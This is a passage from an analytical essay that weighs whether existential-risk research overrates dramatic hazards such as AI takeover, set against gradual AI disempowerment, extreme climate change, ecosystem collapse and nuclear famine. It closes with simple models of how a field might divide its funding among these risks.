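Researchers in the field gave AI major attention well before they had measurements like METR's. Such evidence can justify attention to AI now, but it cannot show whether bias led researchers to the subject 20 years ago. Their reasoning may have been sound, or a dramatic idea may have attracted them and only later gained support.

### Gradual forms of AI risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI risks, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligence, with accumulative risks, in which harms build up gradually. These harms might include convincing disinformation, attacks on computer systems, mass surveillance and lost jobs. A society could survive any one of these serious harms, but together they weaken the institutions and trust it relies on, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

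In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a different slow process, which requires neither a collapse nor a hostile machine. They observe that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they depended on people. Employers need workers, who can bargain or strike, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, organisations that did not rely on people would tend to outcompete those that did, and people would gradually lose their means of influence.

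The process could spread from one part of society to another. Companies that no longer depended on human workers might use their wealth to shape laws, which could make it harder for voters to limit them. Each decision to replace a person might look sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of control could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if everybody survived.

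Part of this argument is almost 40 years old. In *Engines of Creation*, a few pages after the passage on grey goo, Drexler wrote that states had needed people as workers because human labour was "the necessary foundation of power". He warned that with replicators and advanced AI, a state could prosper while discarding anyone, or even everyone. Joy quoted the passage on replicators at length but left out the less dramatic discussion of labour, which has aged better.

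Gradual disempowerment closely fits Kuhlemann's description of an unsexy risk. It builds up slowly through the ordinary choices of managers, customers and officials, and studying it requires economics, political science and history as well as computer science. It differs from her description only in that an advanced technology is part of the cause.

The remedies differ too. If engineers could make AI systems do exactly what their owners want, that would prevent a takeover by a system with goals of its own. But a company could still replace its staff with machines, and a government could still stop depending on its citizens. Protection against the slow version would have to come from measures such as policies on taxation and the ownership of AI systems, and rules about which decisions people must make themselves.

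Sceptics can fairly object that voters would notice they were losing influence long before they lost it all. Governments have taxed wealth and regulated monopolies before, and people who owned shares in AI companies might grow richer without working. An obedient AI adviser might even help citizens organise. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on these corrections failing in many countries at once and on that failure becoming irreversible. No one has observed either. Theories about slow processes are also hard to test, since almost any social trouble can look like an early stage.

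These scenarios complicate the complaint that AI gets too much attention because it is dramatic. Some researchers who study AI are working on the kind of creeping, behavioural problem that Kuhlemann thinks people neglect. To check how far the complaint applies, a reviewer would have to sort the field's AI publications and grants by whether they deal with sudden or gradual scenarios, then compare each group with the evidence for that kind of scenario.

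### What three cases can establish

These histories count against the strongest form of the critics' claim, that a dramatic scenario keeps the field's attention regardless of the evidence. Researchers abandoned grey goo and never took much interest in asteroids. The histories are much weaker evidence against a moderate bias. A field that followed the evidence half the time and drama the other half would still have a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) of following the evidence in all three cases, and the third, superintelligence, is still unresolved.

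The three cases are also a poor sample. All are famous, and a scenario that researchers pursued for years without result is less likely to become famous. The cases also involve different groups. The public and the press sustained interest in grey goo, governments paid for the asteroid search, and existential-risk researchers promoted the study of superintelligence, so evidence about one group may not apply to another.

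Other examples could give a different impression. Joy's essay in Wired recounts that Manhattan Project physicists worried the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation reduced the chance to three in a million, and Edward Teller, who had raised the problem, said he was later able to dismiss it entirely. Someone could cite that case to show that scientists discard dramatic fears when the calculations go against them, or cite Joy to show the reverse.

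Three dramatic hazards also can't show whether researchers respond more slowly to new evidence about undramatic ones, such as those involving soil or fisheries, than to new evidence about AI, which would be a bias. A better study would take every hazard on an early list, such as Bostrom's from 2002, and ask technical specialists to date the main changes in the evidence without seeing data on how much attention each hazard received. Someone else could then check whether publications and grants changed in the same direction, and whether they took longer to do so for the less dramatic hazards.

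## How bad climate change, ecosystem loss and nuclear war could be

Critics of existential-risk research need evidence that the hazards they call neglected are dangerous enough to make neglecting them a serious mistake. Climate scientists, ecologists and people who model nuclear war have supplied some of it. Researchers can explain much more convincingly how climate change, ecosystem loss or nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people than how any of them might kill everyone.

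### Projected warming and its upper tail

If governments keep their current policies, the world will be about 2.7°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates 2.8°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The two estimates are not fully independent, because UNEP uses some of Climate Action Tracker's data.

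UNEP's central projection for warming by 2100 fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025), and has not fallen since. By a rough calculation, this is close to the warming that would occur if emissions stayed flat. UNEP estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate add about 0.1°C. Almost 15 such periods remain before 2100, which would add about 1.5°C to the 1.4°C that has already occurred, for a total of 2.9°C.

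The upper end is less certain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of the gas. The doubling alone would cause about 1.2°C, but feedbacks amplify it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. If each degree of warming causes feedbacks that add a further fraction *f* of a degree, and those feedbacks act on the added warmth too, the total is:

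sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

| Feedback fraction *f* | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C |

Suppose the best estimate of *f* is 0.6 and the error could be 0.2 in either direction. If *f* is actually 0.4, the climate sensitivity is 1°C lower than estimated, but if *f* is 0.8, it is 3°C higher. Symmetric uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces a long tail of high temperatures.

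The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an 18% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. That seems high, because the IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, which would leave no more than 17% above 4°C if the rest were split evenly. There is a real chance of very high sensitivity, but its estimated size depends on whose distribution one uses.

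The New Indian Express' *Global temperature set to cross 2°C by mid-century* (2026) reports a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C of warming on the current trajectory, but doesn't make clear who calculated it. Even a small chance of such warming can matter a great deal, because damage probably rises faster than temperature. If harm grew with the cube of warming, 5.4°C would be eight times as bad as 2.7°C, so a one-in-eight chance of 5.4°C would deserve as much weight as a certain 2.7°C.

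### Four routes to a climate catastrophe

*Climate Endgame* is the best-known argument that researchers should take extreme climate outcomes more seriously. Its eleven authors, who include several prominent climate scientists, call the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored". They define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, which is slightly above the current central projection but within its range. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people today, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They call a loss of 10%, or 800 million people, "decimation", and admit that both thresholds are partly arbitrary.

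Their first reason for concern is that climate change contributed to the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions. By 2100, they write, the current release of carbon may pass thresholds that set off earlier extinctions. These precedents are alarming but only loosely comparable to today. Earlier societies collapsed in particular regions while people elsewhere carried on. The huge lava flows behind three of the mass extinctions lasted hundreds of thousands of years, as Ó hÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, and people, unlike volcanoes, can stop emitting carbon. But the present release is much faster, so species have less time to adapt.

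Warming could also trigger other disasters, such as international conflict or the spread of infectious disease. Kemp and colleagues mapped the places likely to have an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070 and found a striking overlap with today's politically fragile states. They also marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The map shows where these dangers might coincide, but it can't show that heat would cause a war. It also uses present-day fragility to stand in for conditions 50 years later, which the researchers acknowledge is a rough method.

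A third route is many smaller failures happening at once. Lost farmland, water shortages and economic damage might each be manageable, but together they could overwhelm governments and markets, much as the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 spread between countries. Food is the clearest example. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four top maize-producing regions, in which the yearly chance of production losses above 10% is 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. At 7% a year, the chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰), and good stocks might cover the loss. At 86%, bad harvests would be normal, leaving few good years to rebuild stocks.

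Finally, warming could make it harder to recover from a different catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues call this "latent risk", a danger that stays dormant in good times. A country that depends on irrigation, air conditioning and imported grain may cope well with a hot climate until a nuclear war or a pandemic interrupts all three.

### Direct heat or knock-on failures

Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. MacAskill drew on a long 2022 report by the researcher John Halstead. To cause extinction directly, heat would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, from deserts to the Arctic, or leave the survivors unable to support themselves.

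Present harm from climate change is serious but far below the threshold of 10% of people dying. Climate Action Tracker says that climate impacts killed more than 50,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2026, and reaching the threshold would take 16,000 times as many deaths. Kemp and colleagues project that about two billion people could be living with average annual temperatures above 29°C by around 2070. That equals the number of deaths they set as the threshold for a global catastrophe, but it counts people exposed to heat, not deaths. People can survive in such places, as 30 million do today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, though many of the two billion would be poorer farmers who work outdoors.

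Some writers think the direct effects of climate change could be enough to threaten human survival. Kemp and colleagues quote *Our Final Warning*, a popular book on climate science, which concludes that 6°C of warming would endanger the survival of the species. But 6°C is far above the current projection, and even then, cold countries would still have land cooler than the land many people farm today.

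There is also an economic case against climate change causing human extinction. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, a 2022 reply to *Climate Endgame*, describes warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C as a plausible high-end outcome. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, who wrote the reply, cite estimates that this would reduce the world economy in 2100 by 2% to 15%. They add that income per person more than doubles by then in most countries, even in a pessimistic scenario for growth. If a country's income doubled and climate damage then removed 15% of it, its people would still be 70% richer than today.

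Estimates of this kind barely address Kemp and colleagues' main worry, because a model that subtracts a percentage from economic output assumes that the economy still functions. The IPCC also found few quantitative estimates of total damage at 3°C or more. So Burgess and colleagues may be right about the most likely future without telling us much about one in which several large states fail.

The two sides therefore disagree less about heat than about what would follow from it. A simple calculation shows where. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of warming above 3.4°C, a 5% chance that such warming would bring down civilisation worldwide, and a 2% chance that humanity would then never recover:

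0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the last two probabilities were each three times as high, the overall probability would be about 1 in 1,100, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. Climate scientists can help estimate the first probability, but the other two depend on how governments, trade and survivors behave, and nobody has good evidence about them. Kemp and colleagues claim that researchers have hardly tried to find out how high these probabilities are, without claiming that they are high.

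Extreme warming could credibly cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has estimated the probability well. It has no convincing direct path to human extinction, and the indirect paths require several other things to go wrong. An existential-risk researcher who spends little time on heatwaves is probably making a reasonable choice, but ignoring what severe warming would do to food supplies, states and peace is harder to defend.

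### Whether scientists already study the worst cases

Burgess and colleagues agree that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios, but they think scientists already study them too much. The highest emissions scenarios, RCP8.5 and its successor, account for roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts, although many researchers now consider them implausible. Burgess and colleagues also object that *Climate Endgame* relies on SSP3-7.0, a scenario in which the world has no climate policy and still burns a lot of coal in 2100.

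Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that counting mentions of high-emissions scenarios is a poor measure of research on catastrophe. This is fair, since a study might use RCP8.5 to estimate wheat yields in one region without asking whether countries would keep exporting wheat after several bad harvests. The IPCC's reports can therefore contain many mentions of high-emissions scenarios but, as the temperature counts suggested, rather little about high warming and its consequences for society.

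Later projections support Burgess and colleagues on emissions. The 2026 range for current policies, 2.2 to 3.4°C, almost matches the one they called plausible. The heat map in *Climate Endgame* assumed about 2.8°C by 2070. Under current policies, those conditions would arrive about 30 years later, probably with fewer people in the hottest countries than in the map's high-population scenario. The delay would give people more time to adapt, but the danger would remain because Climate Action Tracker expects temperatures to keep rising after 2100 under current policies.

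Burgess and colleagues also warn that exaggeration does harm. Predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped persuade several governments to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion, including under China's one-child policy. This history is awkward for Kuhlemann, whose main example of a neglected risk is overpopulation. Fear of undramatic environmental dangers can also lead to bad decisions. In 2021, Sri Lanka's government banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides because of worries about pollution, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.

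In a longer version of the critique, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke reads *Climate Endgame* as recommending catastrophic scenarios partly because they motivate political action. Kemp and colleagues do write that knowing the worst cases can compel action, and give the example of nuclear winter, which strengthened public support for disarmament after 1983. But they also give reasons unrelated to persuasion. Planners who want to limit the worst outcome have to know what it is, and governments considering emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight need to compare the dangers of acting with those of doing nothing.

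Another difficulty is deciding who should do the work. Replying to the commentators Ruhl and Craig, Kemp, Xu and colleagues accept that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus tends to make its conclusions cautious, but they still value its legitimacy and experience. Existential-risk researchers can study unlikely outcomes without asking governments to approve each sentence, so a small group outside the IPCC could add something to this part of climate research.

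### Tipping points

Much of the remaining uncertainty about extreme warming concerns tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the Earth system keeps changing by itself. Some of these changes would release more greenhouse gas. Thawing permafrost gives off methane and carbon dioxide, and drought and fire could release the carbon stored in the Amazon. Others would cause harm in other ways, for instance by raising sea levels as ice sheets melt or by changing ocean currents that carry heat. Kemp and colleagues are especially worried about cascades, in which passing one threshold makes it easier to pass another.

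According to UNEP's 2026 report, as Mail & Guardian describes it, the danger depends on time as well as temperature. The longer the world stays above 1.5°C, the more likely ice sheets, permafrost, reefs and ocean currents are to suffer irreversible damage. Even the lowest warming path UNEP considers possible peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would then require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether this can be done.

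The Amazon may be one of the closer tipping points. Climate Action Tracker considers 1.5°C of warming combined with deforestation enough to cause widespread forest loss, and possibly a shift to something like savannah. When the forest would tip therefore depends on deforestation as well as warming. People control both, and Brazil cut deforestation in its part of the Amazon by 31% in 2024.

The most dramatic possibility is that the low clouds shading much of the ocean break up. In a 2019 simulation that Ó hÉigeartaigh describes, this happened when carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, and it added 8°C. At today's rate of emissions, concentrations would not approach this level by the end of the century, although Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they could. Another 75 years at this rate would add about 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If half stayed in the air, as has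 happened so far, the concentration would rise from about 430 to about 620 parts per million, less than half the level in the simulation. Weaker natural absorption could raise this figure, but only a very large change would bring it to 1,300.

Tipping points strengthen the case that warming could do permanent damage more than the case that it could cause extinction this century. Large ice sheets take centuries or longer to melt, and the known mechanisms that could abruptly add several degrees of warming require much more carbon dioxide. A slow, irreversible change could still contribute to an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's wider sense if it left the world permanently unable to support a complex civilisation.

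### Local and global ecosystem collapse

Local ecosystems collapse fairly often. A fishery can fail within a few years, and a bleached reef may never recover. But no human has ever seen ecosystems fail worldwide at once. The nearest examples are the five mass extinctions of the past 500 million years, each of which wiped out more than three-quarters of species.

A global collapse is hard to predict for several reasons. Ecologists do not know how most species depend on one another. The species that people need most, such as wheat and cattle, live on farms, where farmers can replace some natural services with fertiliser, pumps or managed bees. Trade makes local collapses easier to survive by moving food to places where harvests fail, but it also lets a shortage in one region raise prices everywhere.

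The number of species lost is also a poor guide to the danger. Suppose five insect species pollinate a crop, any one of them can do the work alone, and each has a 50% chance of dying out. If they die out independently, the chance of losing all five is about 3% (0.5⁵). If they all depend on the same conditions, so that one drought or pesticide would kill all five, the chance is 50%. On average, half the species disappear either way. A researcher estimating the danger to the crop would need to know which case is closer to the truth, and then answer the same question for soils, fisheries and forests.

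If losses are mostly independent, an ecosystem can seem healthy for a long time and then weaken quickly. When each of five pollinators has a 90% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all five rises to 59%. This fits the view of the ecologists Kareiva and Carranza that civilisation would survive biodiversity loss unless something unlikely happened, such as the disappearance of 90% of biodiversity. They report growing scepticism about the evidence that present trends in biodiversity threaten human existence. But counting species is least helpful if stressed ecosystems fail together, a possibility that Kareiva and Carranza consider poorly understood.

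According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the economist Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review shows how much people rely on natural services and gives reason to expect substantial global harm from their decline, but it does not set out a direct path to extinction. Ord treats environmental damage as a source of threats that nobody has yet identified, and wants more research. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself concludes that pollution, soil erosion and deforestation could make civilisation much less resilient, but that a direct link to extinction appears implausible. Some studies have linked hormone-disrupting chemicals to falling fertility. He thinks it is too early to call these chemicals an extinction threat, but worth finding out how they affect whole populations.

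There is less evidence that ecosystem loss could cause a global catastrophe than that extreme warming could, and almost none that it could directly cause extinction. Critics can't yet show that the field is making a serious error by neglecting the subject. But the evidence is lacking partly because of that neglect, and a few studies of simultaneous ecosystem failure would cost little compared with what funders now spend on AI.

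### From warheads to famine

Nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through explosions. Each step from the explosion to the famine depends on the one before:

1. Nuclear weapons set fire to cities, factories and oil facilities.
2. The fires produce smoke containing soot, and their heat carries some of it upwards.
3. Soot that rises above the rain clouds stays in the air for years, because no rain washes it out. Sunlight warms it and lifts it higher.
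4. Winds spread the soot around the world, where it blocks sunlight and cools the surface.
5. Cold, dim and dry growing seasons ruin harvests in countries that had no part in the war.
6. Countries stop exporting food, stocks run out and people starve.

In a 2022 study, Xia and colleagues modelled the later steps, covering crops, livestock and fisheries. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports their finding that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. Two billion deaths would meet Kemp and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe, and five billion is over 60% of humanity.

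Famine accounts for most of these deaths. The United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million people, about 6% of the world's population. If all of them died and nobody else did, the war would be the worst disaster in history but would still fall short of the 10% that the 2022 forecasting tournament counted as a catastrophe. A real war would probably involve other countries too, but whether it reached 10% would depend largely on how much famine the soot caused.

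### The dispute over soot

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with much less reaching the upper atmosphere. The cooling and famine would then be milder. If most of the soot stays low, rain would remove it within days or weeks, too soon for it to cause much cooling or famine.

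The amount of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is the product of several uncertain quantities:

soot aloft = number of fires × area of each × fuel per area × soot per unit of fuel × share that rises high enough

If a modeller overestimated all five by a factor of two, the true amount of soot would be 1/32 of the estimate. In Xia and colleagues' largest case, 150 million tonnes of soot enter the upper atmosphere. A thirty-second of that is just under 5 million tonnes, about the same as their smallest case. Two competent teams could therefore make modestly different, defensible choices at each step and disagree about whether a war would starve most of humanity. Errors also multiply in the other direction, so a modeller whose estimates are too low at every step could badly underestimate the danger.

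Better evidence is hard to get because researchers can't burn a modern city to test the theory. They can improve parts of the chain of estimates from the first fires to the final death toll, for instance by measuring how much fuel cities contain or by having rival teams model the same fire. A 2025 review by the US National Academies stressed how much of that chain is still uncertain. The $491,000 grant to the University of Wisconsin–Madison for modelling the effects of a nuclear war seems small, given how widely the estimates vary and that the work might help narrow them.

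The number of deaths also depends on what survivors do. They could slaughter livestock and eat the grain that would have fed them, plant hardier crops or grow the unusual foods that the field's food-security researchers have proposed. A climate model cannot predict whether countries would share food or ban exports and fight over what remained.

On the superforecasters' 2022 medians, nuclear war causes more expected deaths than AI by 2100 if catastrophes short of extinction kill a fifth of humanity. Xia and colleagues estimate a higher death toll than that for both wars. Someone who accepts these estimates and cares about deaths this century has a good reason to put nuclear war first.

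This reason to study nuclear war is weaker for someone concerned only with extinction. Even in the largest case, about three billion people survive, many of them presumably far from the war, where fishing or farming is still possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. Jehn and colleagues found no cluster of research on nuclear war within the field. That gap might be a reasonable choice if the field were devoted strictly to extinction, but it would be a serious error in a field devoted to global catastrophes, at least if the people already working on nuclear weapons had left the consequences understudied.

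### Arms control after New START

The probability of nuclear war also depends on politics, and recent developments are worrying. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each side inspect the other, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists other reasons for concern, including rising tension between nuclear powers, more threatening rhetoric and new technology that could upset the balance between them.

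The world's nuclear arsenals shrank by over 80%, from more than 70,000 warheads at their peak in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. The United States and Russia held 89% of the remaining warheads, and all other countries together held about 1,400. Xia and colleagues' estimate of more than two billion deaths is for a war between two of those other countries. If the estimate is right, a nuclear war could still cause a global famine even if arsenals shrank much further, and a limit of 1,550 warheads on each side is too high to prevent one.

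Such a treaty can still make war less likely. Inspections and regular exchanges of data help each government understand what the other is doing, which gives it less reason to build more weapons or fire first in a crisis. Losing the treaty may therefore have increased the probability of a nuclear war more than its severity. Anyone who ranks nuclear war using forecasts from 2022 should ask whether the forecasters expected the treaty to end.

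### Several disasters together

None of the three dangers is likely to end humanity alone, but they could make one another worse. Kemp and colleagues' idea of latent risk applies most clearly to a nuclear war in a much warmer world. Soot from the war would make temperatures fall within months and rise again over several years. Farmers who had switched to crops suited to heat would face sudden cold, so the earlier warming would not cancel out the harm from the cooling. If governments had been spraying reflective particles to limit warming and the war stopped them, the warming those particles had masked would return as the soot cleared.

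Damaged ecosystems would leave those survivors with poorer soil, fewer fish and less wild food. Whether they could recover would depend on farming, seeds, fuel and government after the collapse, largely regardless of which disaster came first. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks pandemics might contribute to extinction in combination with other causes, though natural pandemics are very unlikely to cause it by themselves. To estimate the probability of any such sequence, researchers would need models that include the damage from one disaster when simulating the next. *Climate Endgame* proposed an "integrated catastrophe assessment" of this kind in 2022, combining evidence on climate change and other global dangers.

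## How attention turns into priorities

Even if researchers agreed on how bad each hazard could be, they would still have to decide where the next dollar or researcher should go. Many effective altruists decide by asking how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much progress extra work would make) and how neglected it is. Under this rule, a small field can sensibly ignore the biggest risk if other people already spend enough on it. If the field exaggerates a risk, it may therefore draw money and researchers away from another neglected risk instead of from climate change.

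### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving created the rule, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into three quantities:

- importance: good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved;
- tractability: percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar.

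When we multiply them, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million doubles the resources for a problem that already has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% for one that has $1 billion. If the two problems are equally tractable, the better-funded one must be 1,000 times as important for the extra money to do as much good there.

80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for ignoring a problem. Ageing, for example, causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think it very hard to solve. A bad reason, in 80,000 Hours' view, is that most people undervalue those who would benefit, such as future generations. The field's values therefore affect which problems it considers neglected as well as which it considers important.

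How fast an extra dollar loses value as a problem attracts more resources is a factual question. In a post for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns". He argues that in an area with many different problems, each doubling of resources tends to produce the same gain, because people solve the easiest problems first. For example, American regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate although spending on them has grown exponentially. The law predicts this pattern, but he accepts that it may also have other causes.

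### Dividing a budget between three risks

With logarithmic returns, we can work out how a field should divide its money. Let *w* be the weight of a risk (its importance multiplied by its tractability), *o* the outside spending on it and *x* the field's spending. The field wants to make this sum as large as possible, without exceeding its budget:

Σ *w* ln(*o* + *x*)

An extra dollar on a risk is worth *w*/(*o* + *x*), which falls as spending grows. The field should therefore move money between risks until an extra dollar is worth the same on every one it funds. If we call that common value 1/λ, then *o* + *x* = λ*w* for each of those risks, and the rule for all risks is:

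*x* = the larger of 0 and (λ*w* − *o*)

The zero applies when outsiders already spend more than λ*w*, since the field can't take their money and spend it elsewhere. The values of *x* must add up to the budget, which determines λ. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues solve essentially the same problem for engineers who divide power between communication channels. The name "water filling" comes from picturing water poured into a tank with an uneven floor, where the deepest parts fill first and the highest may stay dry.

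Suppose that the field has a budget of 140 and faces three risks, with these invented numbers:

| Risk | Weight | Outside spending | Field spending | Value of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.004 |
| War | 3 | 40 | 60 | 0.03 |
| AI | 3 | 20 | 80 | 0.03 |

War and AI have equal weights, so they should end up with equal totals. Together they have 60 from outside and 140 from the field, so each gets 100. λ is therefore 100/3, or about 33. For climate change, λ*w* is about 133, far below the 1,000 that outsiders already spend.

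Climate change has the greatest weight, but the field is right to give it nothing because an extra unit of funding does 7.5 times as much good on war or AI as on climate change. The field should start to fund climate work only if climate change's weight rose above 30 or the field's own budget rose above 1,440.

Suppose the field overrates AI. The next table shows what it would spend and how much good that would do by the true weights, compared with the most good it could have done.

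| AI's weight in the field's opinion | Climate change | War | AI | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0 | 60 | 80 | 100% |
| 6 | 0 | 27 | 113 | 95% |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 82% |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 82% |

A fourfold or tenfold exaggeration takes all the money away from war. Climate change loses nothing, because it would have received nothing anyway. If these numbers resemble the real situation, critics who think the field overrates AI should object to the effect on nuclear work. The loss is also smaller than they might expect, because AI is neglected in this example and money spent on it still does good.

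Outside spending changes too. If a large funder left and outside spending on war fell from 40 to 10, the field should raise its own spending on war to 75 and cut its spending on AI to 65. If outside spending on AI rose from 20 to 200, the field should spend all 140 on war.

For a small donor, the field's large funders count as outsiders. AI safety has roughly ten times as much philanthropic money as nuclear issues, so if only philanthropy counted, the donor should choose AI only if its weight were more than ten times that of nuclear issues. Government spending on nuclear security would lower that threshold to the extent that it reduces the same danger.

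### Where the model can fail

The zero for climate change depends on treating all 1,000 units of outside spending as work on the same problem. Suppose instead that half of climate change's weight comes from extreme outcomes, and that only 10 of the 1,000 units address them. Extreme climate change then becomes a separate risk with a weight of 2, and the field should spend 42.5 on it, 38.75 on war and 58.75 on AI.

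Whether to split the problem this way depends on whether the aim is to prevent extreme warming, which most of the 1,000 may help to do, or to study its consequences. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does when compared with global health as a whole. Anyone who separates extreme climate change from the rest of climate change should therefore split the other hazards too, for example by separating research on surviving a nuclear war from spending on arsenals.

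Returns may not be logarithmic either. Cotton-Barratt expects them to be higher at the very start of a field and lower at the end. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If returns on all three risks followed a square root, the field would still spend 60 on war, 80 on AI and nothing on climate change, but it would start to fund climate change at a weight of about 9.5 instead of 30.

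*Against neglectedness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some work, such as developing a vaccine and possibly making AI safe, yields almost nothing until it is finished. Suppose war and AI each needed total spending of 150 before anyone benefited. The field could finish the work on either one with its 140, but it would achieve nothing if it brought both to 100, as in the earlier example. Concentrating on one risk would then be sensible, even though it might look like an obsession.

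The post also objects to dismissing climate change simply because it is "not very neglected". 80,000 Hours had listed $8 billion a year of American government spending as an argument against working on it. In the model, outside spending is compared with a risk's weight, so a risk that already gets a lot of money still deserves more if its weight is high enough. Total spending can also mislead when people work against each other. Some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it, and a simple count adds the two efforts together.

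Individual researchers have a further reason to depart from the model. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. A gifted climate scientist might therefore do more good by staying in climate science than by becoming an average AI researcher, even if an extra dollar did 7.5 times as much good when spent on AI.

Finally, the sum treats the risks as separate. If warming makes nuclear war more likely, as 80,000 Hours thinks it could, limiting warming changes how much there is to gain from preventing war. Häggström and Rhodes also describe a paper by James Miller, who found that facing two existential risks can be better than facing one, if the right kind of tension exists between them.

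### How attention could reinforce itself

The model takes the weights as given, but attention may change people's estimates of them. A striking hazard might attract researchers, who would write detailed scenarios. The scenarios might raise estimates of the danger and bring in funding for more researchers. The field could then drift away from the evidence without anyone making an obvious error.

The strength of such a loop depends on how much of a change survives each trip around it. Suppose that a vivid film raises the estimate for a hazard by 10%, and that one trip passes on a fraction *g* of any increase. The eventual increase is:

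10% / (1 − *g*)

If each of the four links (researchers to scenarios, scenarios to estimates, estimates to funding, and funding back to researchers) passed on 80% of a change, *g* would be about 0.41 and the eventual increase would be 17%. If each passed on 95%, the eventual increase would be 54%. If *g* were 1, the increase would continue until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured *g* for any existential risk, and the evidence is stronger for some links than for others.

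There is some evidence that the field attracts people who already consider its risks serious. 80,000 Hours concedes that researchers presumably work on these risks because they think them so important, and that we should therefore expect high estimates from them. But this selection would occur whether vivid stories or sound arguments had first convinced them.

The evidence that researchers favour hazards with good stories is mostly opinion. In an interview reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a specialist in the arts and humanities said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" that make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this does not mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

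Experiments, including older work on the conjunction fallacy, support the idea that stories affect risk estimates, at least among the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that alarming headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People who have thought about a hazard for longer may be harder to persuade, since four months of argument hardly changed anyone's forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

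Funders respond to risk estimates. Coefficient Giving, for example, mentions expert forecasts when it explains its growing AI grants. Funders should respond this way, so it does harm only if something irrelevant has already inflated the estimates. More funding also does not automatically produce more researchers, because AI safety is short of people.

Crowding also slows the loop. With logarithmic returns, doubling the money for a hazard halves the value of the next dollar, so estimates of the danger would have to double to keep that dollar equally attractive. Donors who consider neglectedness would move to another hazard early on, while those who give to whatever everyone is discussing would stay.

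### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

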